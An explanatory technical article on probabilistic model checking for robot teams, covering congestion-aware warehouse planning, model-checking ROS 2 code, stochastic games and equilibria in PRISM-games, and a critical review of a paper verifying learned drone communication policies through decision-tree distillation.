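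The robots plan one after another, and each adds its route to a shared table. The next robot uses this table to compute how crowded each aisle will probably be when it gets there. Suppose two robots have already planned, and the probabilities that they will be in a narrow aisle when the third reaches it are 0.5 and 0.2. The aisle is then empty with probability 0.4, contains one robot with probability 0.5 and contains both with probability 0.1. If crossing takes 10 seconds on average in an empty aisle, 14 with one other robot and 30 with two, the expected time is 14 seconds, so a 13-second detour is faster. If the third robot arrives later, when both probabilities have fallen to 0.1, the expected time is 10.9 seconds and the aisle is faster.

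The policy depends on the time as well as the place, so a robot that is running late may choose a different route. A robot can follow the policy without radio contact, using only its own position and a clock. The first robot to plan has no information about the others and assumes the aisles are empty.

The 2020 experiment used five simulated robots in a warehouse whose two halves are connected by a short tunnel and a longer one. In the hardest problem, all five had to cross to the other half. Street and colleagues compared their planner with one that almost entirely avoids putting robots in the same aisle and one that ignores the other robots. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded:

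| Robots that had to cross | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that models congestion | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 16 |
| Planner that avoids other robots | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Planner that ignores other robots | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 5 |

Street and colleagues conclude that their planner beats both alternatives, because it succeeds far more often than the planner that ignores congestion and is at least as fast as the cautious one. But the cautious planner succeeded in 117 of 120 runs and theirs in 110, so an operator who cares most about every robot arriving should prefer the cautious one. The failures occurred because the standard software that steers each robot around obstacles often could not handle several robots in a tight space. The planning model assumed that every crossing eventually succeeds.

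The journal version, *Congestion-Aware Policy Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems* (Street, Pütz and colleagues, 2021), used steering software adapted to teams, with a central program that makes robots wait when their paths cross. Over 40 runs per problem, the last robot arrived significantly sooner than with the cautious planner in all six problems, and sooner than with the planner that ignores other robots in three. In separate tests on artificial maps, planning for up to 15 robots avoided the exponential growth of the joint model, although an occasional crowded problem took much longer. Four congestion bands gave routes about as fast as ten and took much less computing. With only two or three bands, the routes were slower because the planner treated one other robot in an aisle almost the same as nine.

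### Uncertain travel times

The exponential delays of a continuous-time Markov chain describe driving down an aisle poorly. If the average crossing takes 10 seconds, an exponential delay gives a 39% chance of finishing in under 5, which may be physically impossible. A phase-type distribution can model the crossing more realistically by splitting it into several exponential stages. With ten stages averaging one second each, the average is still 10 seconds, but the chance of finishing in under 5 drops to 3%. But the aisle then needs ten states instead of one, and two robots in two such aisles have 100 joint states.

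This makes the joint model of a whole team very large, and the 2021 paper reports that checking it was impractical for more than two robots. Street and colleagues instead keep a separate chain for each robot and correct it once all the robots have planned. They recompute one robot's chain with the latest congestion probabilities, put the result in the table, and move on to the next robot, repeating until the results barely change. This improves the predictions without changing the routes. PRISM can then compute, for example, the probability that a robot arrives within a minute. For ten robots, the correction took 28 minutes on average with the best order of updates.

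The result is an estimate without a bound on its error. Multiplying separate probabilities treats the robots' positions as independent, but when one robot delays another in an aisle, the delay also affects when both reach the next aisle. On artificial maps, the corrected chains came close to the results of 1,000 sampled runs of the joint model. In the simulated warehouse, both methods usually predicted shorter times than the robots needed. Street and colleagues point to several simplifications: the model counts the robots in an aisle only when another one enters, ignores which way they are driving, and reuses data for all aisles of the same length.

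*Context-Aware Modelling for Multi-Robot Systems Under Uncertainty* (Street, Lacerda and colleagues, 2022) keeps the joint model, in which the time an action takes depends on what the other robots are doing, and samples runs from it instead of checking them all. The samples agreed well with the physics simulator Gazebo. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) applies congestion bands to people. It predicts where people will walk and uses this to calculate the probability that each part of a robot's route is crowded.

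### Does the code match the model?

The robots' software is separate from the model, so an engineer who writes it by hand may introduce a mistake that is not in the model or omit one of the model's rules. Running the computed policy directly, as Parker's navigation software does, avoids part of this problem, but the steering software underneath can still cause failures, as it did in the 2020 warehouse experiment.

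Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) developed a model and robot code side by side in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*. ROS 2 is a common framework in which robot software runs as separate programs that exchange messages. Timed Rebeca is a modelling language with a similar structure, in which each object handles its messages one at a time and can delay a message by a set amount. Its checker covers every possible order of events and can show that a collision is possible, but not how likely it is, because the model contains no probabilities.

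Trinh and colleagues model five square robots, each 40 centimetres wide, crossing a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The modelled robots jump from cell to cell, so a collision that happens as they move between cells could go undetected if the grid were too coarse. The researchers therefore require cells narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, which is 28.3 centimetres, and use cells of 25.5 centimetres. A robot must also take longer than two laser scans to cross a cell. With ten scans a second, this limits its speed to 1.275 metres per second.

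They checked six configurations and ran the ROS 2 code five times for each:

| Configuration | States explored | Result of the check | Failed runs of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed speeds, first set | 19,264 | no collision | 0 of 5 |
| Mostly equal speeds, one faster robot | 20,554 | no collision | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed speeds, second set | 15,747 | no collision | 0 of 5 |
| All at 0.9 m/s, slower scanning | 3,074 | collision | 3 of 5 |
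| All at 0.5 m/s, same waiting time | 6,816 | collision | 2 of 5 |
| Up to 1.0 m/s, slower scanning | 1,740 | collision | 5 of 5 |

The fifth configuration shows that exhaustive checking can catch failures that a few test runs miss. The robots drive well below the speed limit, but they move in step and reach the crossings together. If the code fails in 40% of runs, an engineer who tests it five times has an 8% chance of seeing no failure.

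The clean runs are weaker evidence that the model matches the code. Code that failed 45% of the time would still pass five runs in a row one time in twenty. Trinh and colleagues had also adjusted the model until it behaved like the code in selected scenarios, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. They compared the model and code by hand, which they describe as error-prone, and they want future tools to generate both from a single description.

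Each check covers only one choice of starting points, goals, speeds and waiting times. A check with ten robots on a larger grid, with paths confined to a 50 by 50 area, produced 434,615 states. With more robots or longer paths, the checker ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop, mainly because every state stores the robots' complete planned paths. The model was compared only with the code, using laser readings generated by the program and no physical robot or physics simulator. A slipping wheel or a missed obstacle could therefore still cause a collision that neither the model nor the code would show.

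## Robots and other agents with different goals

The warehouse robots in the last section have one operator, who can compute a single plan for them all, but robots from different companies make their own choices, as does a human driver who shares the road with a robot. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, treats such cases as games. In one of its standard examples, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the other's starting corner. In each step a robot moves one cell towards its goal, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Obstacles divert a quarter of the moves, so a robot that heads north-west goes north or west instead, one time in eight each. The robots crash if they land in the same cell.

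### Why an MDP fits badly

An MDP has only one decision-maker, so an engineer who models the crossing as an MDP has to decide how to represent the second robot's choices. If one policy makes the choices for both robots, the checker finds the best joint plan, on the assumption that the second robot will follow it. The engineer could instead replace the second robot's choices with probabilities estimated from logs of how often it turned left or right. This works if the second robot behaves the same way whatever the first one does. But a robot with its own goal may react to the first robot, and the logged frequencies then no longer describe its behavior.

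PCTL requires the MDP to meet the requirement under every policy, which does not help here because some of those policies have the first robot drive into the second on purpose.

### Taking turns or choosing at once

A stochastic game assigns every choice to a particular player. In a turn-based stochastic game, the states are divided among the players, and the owner of a state picks the action there. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a human operator who tells a robot to go east or west, after which the robot decides whether to go slowly or fast. If player 1 wants to reach a target and player 2 wants to prevent it, the equation for the best achievable probability has a maximum in some states and a minimum in others:

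x(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′), if player 1 owns s

x(s) = min over a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′), if player 2 owns s

In a concurrent stochastic game, all players choose their actions at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. With two players, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is δ(s, (a₁, a₂))(s′), which depends on both actions. The grid is a concurrent game because neither robot waits to see where the other is heading.

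A requirement for a game also has to state who is on whose side. The logic rPATL does this by putting a coalition of players in double angle brackets before a PCTL-style formula. The question "what is the highest probability that robots 1 and 2 reach the goal, whatever the others do?" becomes

⟨⟨robot1, robot2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F goal ]

PRISM-games turns this into a game between two players. One chooses the moves of robots 1 and 2, and the other chooses everyone else's moves and tries only to keep the two robots from their goal. The result is the highest probability of reaching the goal that the coalition can guarantee, whatever policy the others follow. This figure is cautious because real bystanders rarely work together against a robot. But achieving it requires close cooperation within the coalition. If the best joint move is random, robots 1 and 2 have to use the same random draw.

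The formulas are still easy to misread. *Probabilistic Verification of Concurrent Autonomous Systems* (Parker, 2021) gives the example ⟨⟨robot1, robot3⟩⟩ P>0.99 [ F≤10 (goal1 ∨ goal3) ]. The symbol ∨ means "or", so the formula requires only one of the two robots to reach its goal. Requiring both to arrive takes a different formula.

### Two corridors

Suppose robot 1 can cross a building through corridor A, which is short and narrow, or corridor B, which is longer and a little wider. Robot 2 picks a corridor at the same moment. The table gives the probability that robot 1 arrives on time:

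| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes A | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot 1 takes B | 0.75 | 0.35 |

If robot 1 always takes A, it is guaranteed only a 0.15 chance of arriving, and if it always takes B, only 0.35. If it instead takes A with probability p, its chance of arriving is 0.15p + 0.75(1 − p) when robot 2 takes A, and 0.95p + 0.35(1 − p) when robot 2 takes B. The first falls as p grows and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 0.55. Choosing at random raises the guarantee from 0.35 to 0.55 because robot 2 cannot tell in advance which corridor to block. The guarantee no longer holds if robot 2 can predict the random draw.

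Meeting robot 2 lowers robot 1's chance of success by 0.80 in corridor A and by 0.40 in corridor B. Robot 1 should therefore use A half as often as B, or a third of the time, even though A is the better corridor.

A turn-based model of the same junction gives different answers. If robot 1 commits first, robot 2 follows it into the same corridor and the guarantee is 0.35. If robot 2 commits first, robot 1 takes the other corridor and the guarantee is 0.75. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) also found a difference between the two kinds of game in a larger model, where an investor faces a rival and a hostile market. Over three months, the investor could secure an expected profit of 3.75 when the players took turns and about 4.33 when they chose at the same time.

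For a concurrent game, the checker solves a table like this one for every state in every round of value iteration. The entry for actions a and b is Σ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · x(s′), where x holds the values from the previous round.

### When the goals differ but are not opposed

The figure of 0.55 applies when robot 2's only goal is to stop robot 1. More often, robot 2 has its own destination. Suppose that robot 2, like robot 1, arrives with probability 0.95 if it is alone in A, 0.75 if it is alone in B, 0.15 if the robots meet in A and 0.35 if they meet in B.

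A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither robot can improve its own chance by changing only its own policy. Robot 1 in A and robot 2 in B is an equilibrium, because robot 1 would drop from 0.95 to 0.35 by switching and robot 2 from 0.75 to 0.15. The reverse arrangement is another. In a third, each robot tosses a fair coin and arrives with probability 0.55. PRISM-games looks for an equilibrium with the highest total, which is 1.70 here. The query is

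⟨⟨robot1 : robot2⟩⟩max=? ( P[ F goal1 ] + P[ F goal2 ] )

Two equilibria tie at 1.70, so PRISM-games returns the one that is better for player 1. If two robots computed their plans separately and each listed itself as player 1, both would enter A and arrive with probability 0.15.

Robot 1's 0.95 probability of arriving therefore depends on robot 2 taking B. An equilibrium ensures only that robot 2 has nothing to gain by switching to A. Robot 2 may still switch because of a fault or an old map, or because the engineer was wrong about its goal. Robot 1 then arrives with probability 0.15, far below the 0.55 it could have guaranteed even if robot 2 were trying to stop it. The worst-case policy avoids this risk, but it gives robot 1 exactly 0.55 even if robot 2 always takes B, when taking A would give 0.95.

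A shared signal can make an equilibrium fairer. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2023) describes correlated equilibria, in which players choose their actions according to a random public signal. If a traffic light sends one robot into A and the other into B, with each equally likely to get A, both arrive with probability 0.85, and neither gains by ignoring the light. Parker adds that such equilibria take less computation to find, and describes a fairness criterion that minimises the difference between the players' results. Without a signal, this criterion would select the coin-tossing equilibrium, in which each robot arrives with probability 0.55 and both do worse than in either of the other equilibria.

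### Results on the grid

Kwiatkowska and colleagues first computed the probability that robot 1 can reach its corner without a crash, whatever robot 2 does. It was 0.912 on a 5 × 5 grid, 0.939 on 10 × 10 and 0.958 on 20 × 20, since a larger grid gives the robots more room to avoid each other. If both robots follow the best equilibrium, each arrives with probability 1 on any grid of 4 × 4 or larger. According to PRISM's *Robot Coordination* page, robot 1's worst-case probability first falls as steering becomes less reliable, but on larger grids it then rises again because robot 2 also loses control.

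Deadlines make cooperation harder. On a 3 × 3 grid with only two steps allowed, each robot has to make two diagonal moves through the centre. If both try, robot 1 arrives only if both its moves work and robot 2's first move goes astray, which has probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.14. The same holds for robot 2. Robot 1 could do just as well against a robot trying to ram it.

If robot 2 went around the edge instead, robot 1 would arrive with probability 0.49 and robot 2 with probability 0.02. The sum of these probabilities would rise from 0.28 to 0.52, so an operator who owned both robots would choose this plan. But this plan is not an equilibrium, because robot 2 can raise its chance from 0.02 to 0.14 by taking the diagonal. PRISM-games maximises the total only among equilibria, and the only equilibrium here is the one with a total of 0.28. With slightly longer deadlines on odd-sized grids,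 the best equilibrium sends one robot along the diagonal and the other on a longer route, so their chances are unequal.

Grids of even size have no central cell, so the robots can both take the diagonal and "jump over each other", in the words of the PRISM page. On a 4 × 4 grid with three steps, each robot arrives with probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. Halfway across, they swap cells. This is not a crash in the model, because they are never in the same cell at the same moment, but real robots would collide head-on. The equilibrium result of 1 has the same limitation, since it guarantees only that the robots never share a cell.

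The robots in the model also cannot wait, so neither can let the other pass first, which would be the simplest solution. The method for equilibria without a deadline requires games that are certain to end, and a game might never end if both robots could wait indefinitely.

### Model sizes and run times

A robot leaves its starting cell on the first move and can never return. On a grid with n cells the model therefore has (n − 1)² states after the start, plus the starting state itself. Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran the checks on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. In the columns with a deadline, the number of steps allowed equals the length of the grid's side:

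| Grid | States | Transitions | Worst case, with deadline | Equilibrium, with deadline | Equilibrium, fewest expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 226 | 6,610 | 0.06 s | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
| 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 201,650 | 1.4 s | 1.5 s | 11 s |
| 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 1,221,074 | 7.3 s | 12 s | 230 s |
| 16 × 16 | 65,026 | 4,198,450 | 41 s | 57 s | 3,284 s |
| 24 × 24 | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 232 s | 1,740 s | – |

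The tool spends most of its time solving the small games at each state. For a worst-case query it has to find one number per game, but for an equilibrium query it has to find every equilibrium to pick the best. If two players have m actions each, there are (2ᵐ − 1)² combinations of actions they might mix, which is 49 for robots with three actions each and more than 4 billion for 16. In one test game with 12 actions per player, the tool took 6,368 seconds to find all 523,251 equilibria.

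Adding robots therefore increases the computation in two ways. A third robot on the 12 × 12 grid would raise the number of states from about 20,000 to 2.9 million. A coalition of two robots with three moves each would also have nine joint moves, so each small game would be larger. When players have choices in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the practical limit for two hours of computing at hundreds of thousands of states for worst-case queries and tens of thousands for equilibria. Analysing three robots with three different goals requires equilibria between more than two sides, which *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) covers.

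The answers are also less certain than those for MDPs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues presented the first version of the equilibrium method in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) and warned that value iteration does not guarantee precision here. In the 2020 case studies without deadlines, they checked the computed equilibria and found that no player could gain by deviating.

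### The cost in theory

An algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in an MDP in time polynomial in the size of the model. For turn-based games, deciding whether a coalition can secure at least a given probability is in both NP and co-NP, which means that every correct answer, yes or no, has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

In a turn-based game, a policy for the coalition can prove a "yes" answer, and a policy for the opponents can prove a "no". The best policies for reaching a target need neither memory nor randomness, so each policy is just a list with one action per state. Once one side's list is fixed, only the other side has choices left, and the game becomes an MDP that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the right list. The bound for concurrent games is weaker. Their problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems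 solvable with polynomial memory but possibly in exponential time.

These bounds matter less in practice than the number of states. Parker notes that value iteration works well for turn-based games despite the worse bound. The polynomial bounds are also polynomial in the size of the joint model, so state explosion remains a problem.

### Limited sight, limited memory and uncertain numbers

The grid example assumes that each robot always knows where the other one is and that the engineer knows every probability exactly. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) instead covers agents that see only certain features of the state, and probabilities that may differ from the ones in the model.

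An agent with limited sight needs memory. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, a robot cannot tell two cells of a small grid apart, though it should go east in one and south in the other. Any policy that depends only on the current observation has no chance of reaching the goal safely, while a policy that goes east twice and then south has a fair chance. With unlimited memory, however, the verification problem is undecidable, as it is for partially observable MDPs. Berthon and colleagues therefore limit each coalition member to a fixed number of memory states. This is more flexible than storing the last few observations. For example, a robot that reads a sign at the entrance telling it which of two doors to use, and then spends an unpredictable time in a corridor, needs only two memory states to remember the door, whereas a record of its last ten observations might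 no longer include the sign.

The paper covers two kinds of uncertainty. In one, every probability can be off by up to ε, as in an interval model. In the other, the probabilities depend on shared unknown quantities and change together. The two can give very different guarantees. In the paper's running example, two companies either treat their wastewater or discharge it into a river. If only one of them treats it, water of normal quality becomes high-quality with probability 0.5 + x, and high-quality water stays that way with probability 0.75 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.25. One company can then ensure high quality two steps later with probability (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is at least 0.375. If the two probabilities could take their worst values separately, the guarantee would be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Probabilities in a robot model are linked in the same way when a wet floor affects every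 corridor in the building at once.

The cost depends on how many unknown quantities there are:

- With errors of up to ε, or with a fixed number of unknown quantities, the problem is in NP for a single requirement such as "robots 1 and 2 can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9".
- If requirements about one coalition contain requirements about another, the problem moves up to NP with an NP solver as a subroutine.
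- With any number of unknown quantities, it becomes a problem about real numbers with several layers of "there is" and "for all", which is much harder.

For a robot team, this favours models with a few shared causes of error, such as floor grip or battery age, over models with a separate unknown for every robot and corridor. These are upper bounds, and Berthon and colleagues leave open exactly how hard the problems are. They provide no tool or experiments.

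A positive answer from such a check would be strong, because the opponents are allowed to see everything, remember everything and choose at random. A negative answer is weaker, because it may mean only that the coalition needs more memory. The first two results also cover only coalitions that do not randomise. In the corridor example, such a policy secures 0.35, while a randomised one secures 0.55.

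Berthon and colleagues leave for future work how large the errors can become before a given policy fails. In the two-corridor example, if all four probabilities in the table are too high by ε, robot 1's guarantee is 0.55 − ε, which still meets a requirement of 0.5 if ε is at most 0.05.

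## Drones that learned their own behaviour

The robots in the grid game followed policies that PRISM-games had computed, but many robot teams get theirs from reinforcement learning. The robots practise in simulation, and a training program adjusts their behaviour to increase a numerical reward for good results. The outcome is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands of learned numbers that turns sensor readings into actions. Nobody wrote its rules down, so a verifier can't simply copy them into a PRISM model. In 2023, Parker named the verification of such policies as a natural next step for probabilistic model checking.

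Farooq and Iqbal (2026) took that step for teams of three, five and seven simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, a paper accepted at the robotics conference IROS 2026.

The drones search a grid of 20 × 20 cells for three stationary targets. In each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell. It can detect targets up to two cells away, and it sends one of 128 message codes to every drone within eight cells. The codes have no preset meaning, and the drones learn to use them during training. A mission ends when the team has found all three targets or after 200 steps, but collisions don't end it. The team earns 10 points per target and 100 more for finding all three, and it loses 1 point per collision and 0.01 per step. The trained drones succeeded in 73.8% of their missions.

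### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action. For example, the first question might be whether the nearest target is within three cells, the second whether another drone is within two, and the resulting action "left". Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions from 1,000 simulated missions and used a standard algorithm, CART, to build one tree per drone that reproduces the network's choices as often as possible.

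Trees that used only the network's 14 raw inputs agreed with it on 78.2% of new decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore computed 50 more meaningful features. Agreement rose to 89.4% after adding distances to targets, neighbours and the edge of the grid, to 94.7% after adding information about messages, and to 97.9% after adding information about mission progress. With seven drones, agreement was 96.8%. Each tree contains about 1,800 conditions, and a drone checks at most 15 of them per decision.

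The agreement covers only situations from the recorded missions. After one mistake, a tree may steer its drone into a situation that the network would have avoided and for which the tree has no example to copy. VIPER, a copying method that *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies to teams, reduces this problem by building a series of trees and adding new examples from the network for the situations that earlier trees got into. Farooq and Iqbal appear to have collected their examples only once.

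Farooq and Iqbal also copied drones trained with two other methods, TarMAC and CommNet, in which a message is a list of 64 numbers instead of a single code. These drones found the targets about as often, but their trees agreed with the networks only 86.3% and 84.7% of the time, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the lower agreement to information lost when they sorted the continuous messages into 128 groups for PRISM, but trees that used the original numbers did no better (85.1%), so the grouping can't be the main reason. A tree tests one number at a time, which probably suits a single code better than 64 numbers that have meaning only in combination. These results give a designer who plans to verify a team a reason to choose coded messages before training.

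### From trees to a Markov chain

Farooq and Iqbal translate each tree into PRISM's language. The model's variables are whole numbers and include each drone's position, velocity and latest message, the targets found and the time step. The translation has to express every question in a tree using these variables. For example, "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?".

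The grid follows fixed rules, so the only randomness comes from the drones' starting cells and from each drone sometimes taking a different action from the one its tree recommends. Suppose 100 decisions not used to build the tree end at the answer "up", and the network chose "up" in 94 of them. The drone in the model then moves up with probability 0.94 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.015. If the drones always follow their trees' recommendations, the chance of a collision drops from 0.3% to 0.25%.

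### Checking two drones at a time

A joint model of five drones would need 400⁵, or about 10¹³, states for their positions alone. Farooq and Iqbal check the drones in pairs instead and add up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(the pair collides)

This is the union bound. It holds however much the collisions depend on each other, unlike multiplying the drones' individual probabilities. N drones form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21.

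The two drones in a pair also react to the rest of the team, so the model has to represent the other drones too. Farooq and Iqbal replaced them with simpler drones that move at random, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 further simulated missions. They sorted the situations in those missions into 48 types by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance to them. A typical type had 87 observations.

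The sum is therefore an upper bound only if the pairs' probabilities are correct. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the whole team in one model, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from summing the pairs' probabilities.

| Drones | Pairs | Computing time | Time per pair | Summed collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 min | 6 min | 0.12% |
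| 5 | 10 | 52 min | 5 min | 0.3% |
| 7 | 21 | 3 h 46 min | 11 min | 0.41% |

The published formula for the computing time, 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes, does not fit these measurements. It gives about 400 minutes for five drones.

The pair models also seem too small. Farooq and Iqbal report about 160,000 reachable states per pair, almost exactly the number of ways to place two drones on the grid (400 × 400). A model that starts from every placement and also counts up to 200 time steps should have many times more states, even before messages and targets are included, so PRISM probably checked a simpler model than the one in the paper.

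### What the checks returned

For five drones, the team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions and published the comparison for six requirements. The table shows these and three others:

| Requirement | Limit | Trees, in PRISM | Networks, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
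| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The drones get stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| The team stays in radio contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target found | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets found within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture of a target | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
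| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – |

The two failed requirements are finding all the targets and taking on different roles. Farooq and Iqbal regard the first as a performance problem, not a safety problem, which is reasonable. However, another of the 18 requirements is that the team finds at least three targets with probability at least 0.7. There are only three targets, and Farooq and Iqbal evaluate every requirement over the same 200 steps, so this is the first failed requirement with a stricter limit, yet the paper counts it as met. The networks' 48.2% also conflicts with the 73.8% success rate from training, unless "success" means something else there.

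### From the trees back to the networks

The trees are only copies, and the drones would fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a formula for how far the two can differ. If the tree has probability p̂ of a bad event and disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of decisions, then over H steps the network's probability is at most

p̂ + H × ε

The bound holds because the tree and the network behave identically until they first disagree, and at worst every disagreement leads to a collision. For these drones the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this is uninformative, since a probability can never exceed 1. For the bound to stay below the 1% limit, the tree could disagree with the network only once in about 28,600 decisions.

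Even that covers only one drone's decisions. Five drones make up to 1,000 decisions per mission, any of which can differ, so the same argument for the whole team gives 0.003 + 1,000 × 0.021 ≈ 21.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on the simulated missions to show that the results carry over. They describe the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but all six published differences, including the three for safety, are larger than their intervals. The collision figures, for example, differ by 0.1 percentage points, with an interval of ±0.09. The trees and the networks therefore do behave differently. The trees did worse in all six cases, so their results are at least cautious estimates of how the networks perform.

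About 68% of the disagreements happen when a drone has three or more others in radio range, and only 7% when another drone is within two cells. The paper uses this to explain why the safety results carry over well. But the 7% is reassuring only if the drones spend at least 7% of their time that close together, and the paper doesn't report how much time they do. If they spend 1% of their time there, disagreements are about seven times as frequent as average in the situations that lead to collisions.

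The simulated missions are good evidence by themselves. A rate of 0.2% means about 20 missions in 10,000 had a collision, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for that count is about 0.12% to 0.31%. This puts the networks' collision rate well below 1% without using any trees, pairs or neighbour estimates. PRISM has no choices to maximise over in this model, so it computes an average, which simulation can estimate directly.

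Simulation takes a lot of computation when the limit is something like one collision in a million missions. The trees don't help with so low a limit, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is a thousand times larger.

The trees do offer a way to see why a drone does something. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that engineers extract the 8 to 15 questions that lead to a risky decision. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), a small tree can be a poor copy of a complex policy, so these extracts are better for explaining a decision than for replacing the network.

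An operator could also fly the drones with the full trees, and the differences between tree and network would then no longer matter. If the PRISM figures are right, the team would do only modestly worse, finding all the targets in 43.8% of missions instead of 48.2%. The estimates of how the other drones behave would still need checking.

### Errors that add up over the pairs

Farooq and Iqbal also consider what happens if the neighbour estimates are wrong. When they used half of the 1,000 missions, the collision probability moved by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for each pair and multiply it by 21 pairs to get 1.68 percentage points. Adding that to the 0.41% for seven drones gives 2.09%, about twice the 1% safety threshold, although they say the total is "well below" it. For five drones the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, also above the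 threshold.

The multiplication looks like a mistake, since the 0.08 seems to be the change in the total for all pairs. Without the multiplication, the seven-drone figure would be at most 0.49%. However, one comparison between all the data and half of it shows the typical size of the error, not the largest possible one. So the paper contains no valid worst-case bound for the neighbour estimates, and the error is probably small but of unknown size.

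In larger teams, the sum over all pairs can exceed the limit even when each pair is safe. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair, the average for five drones, the sum would be 1.35%. But the average per pair fell from 0.04% with three drones to 0.03% with five and 0.02% with seven, and at 0.02% the sum for ten drones would be about 0.9%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking clusters of nearby drones together, which leaves fewer terms to add.

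To get a real upper bound, the paper proposes replacing the estimated probabilities with intervals. It projects that this would raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below 1%. The projection assumes 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals with a width of 0.03 to 0.05, but 87 observations cannot give intervals that narrow. The interval is about 0.06 wide for an action that never occurred in 87 observations, and about 0.18 wide for one that occurred 90% of the time. With correctly computed intervals, the bound could well exceed 1%. More simulated missions would narrow the intervals, and they are easy to run.

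### Where the drones start

All the probabilities are averages over random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal state that these averages do not cover unusual starts, such as drones starting in a cluster or at the edge of the grid. Real teams usually take off from one place, so a clustered start is normal for them.

The reported results do not seem to fit random starting positions either. If five drones start in different random cells, two of them are adjacent (side by side or diagonally) in about 17% of missions. With a minimum distance of two cells, the paper's example value, at least 17% of missions would break the distance requirement before any drone moves, but the reported figure is 2.8%. Two random cells are within eight cells of each other only 34% of the time, so any given drone starts with no other drone in radio range in at least 19% of missions. The team could then stay in contact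 throughout at most 81% of missions, but the paper reports 94.3%. Perhaps the drones started closer together than the paper describes, but not too close, or the checks began only after a few steps.

Farooq and Iqbal point out that an engineer can change the starting positions in the PRISM model and rerun the check without building new trees. However, the trees and the neighbour estimates come from missions with the old starting positions. Most disagreements between tree and network occur when several drones are close together, so the old trees would be least reliable for a clustered start.

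As in the grid game, drones that swap cells do not count as colliding.

### Where the 1% limit comes from

Farooq and Iqbal base their safety limits on aviation standards. They write that a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability that drones lose their separation to 1%. The document in their reference list, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), advises pilots on how to scan the sky for other aircraft. It contains no such limit and does not mention drones. The FAA cancelled it in 2016, and neither the 2016 nor the 2022 edition sets such a limit. The 2022 edition advises pilots to remain vigilant to avoid collisions with drones, and states that it is not mandatory.

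Farooq and Iqbal set a limit of 1% for collisions and 5% for loss of separation, which means coming too close. The drones lost separation in 2.8% of missions, which is within the 5% limit but would exceed a limit of 1%.

An operator has to decide what risk is acceptable, because this circular gives no guidance on it. A team that flies ten missions a day would have a collision about once a month if the risk were 0.3% per mission, and about every ten days if it were 1%.

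### Contracts between drones

Farooq and Iqbal also propose using contracts to verify larger teams. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves that one component behaves correctly as long as the others meet certain conditions, and then proves separately that the others meet them. This avoids having to build a model of all the components at once.

One example of a promise is that a drone sends an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9 whenever it is within three cells of another drone. Suppose a drone that gets the message collides in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and a drone that doesn't get it collides in 1 of 500. The probability of a collision in each encounter is then at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029, whatever else the other drone does. The drones invented the 128 codes themselves, so the engineer would first have to find out which one means "avoid", if any does.

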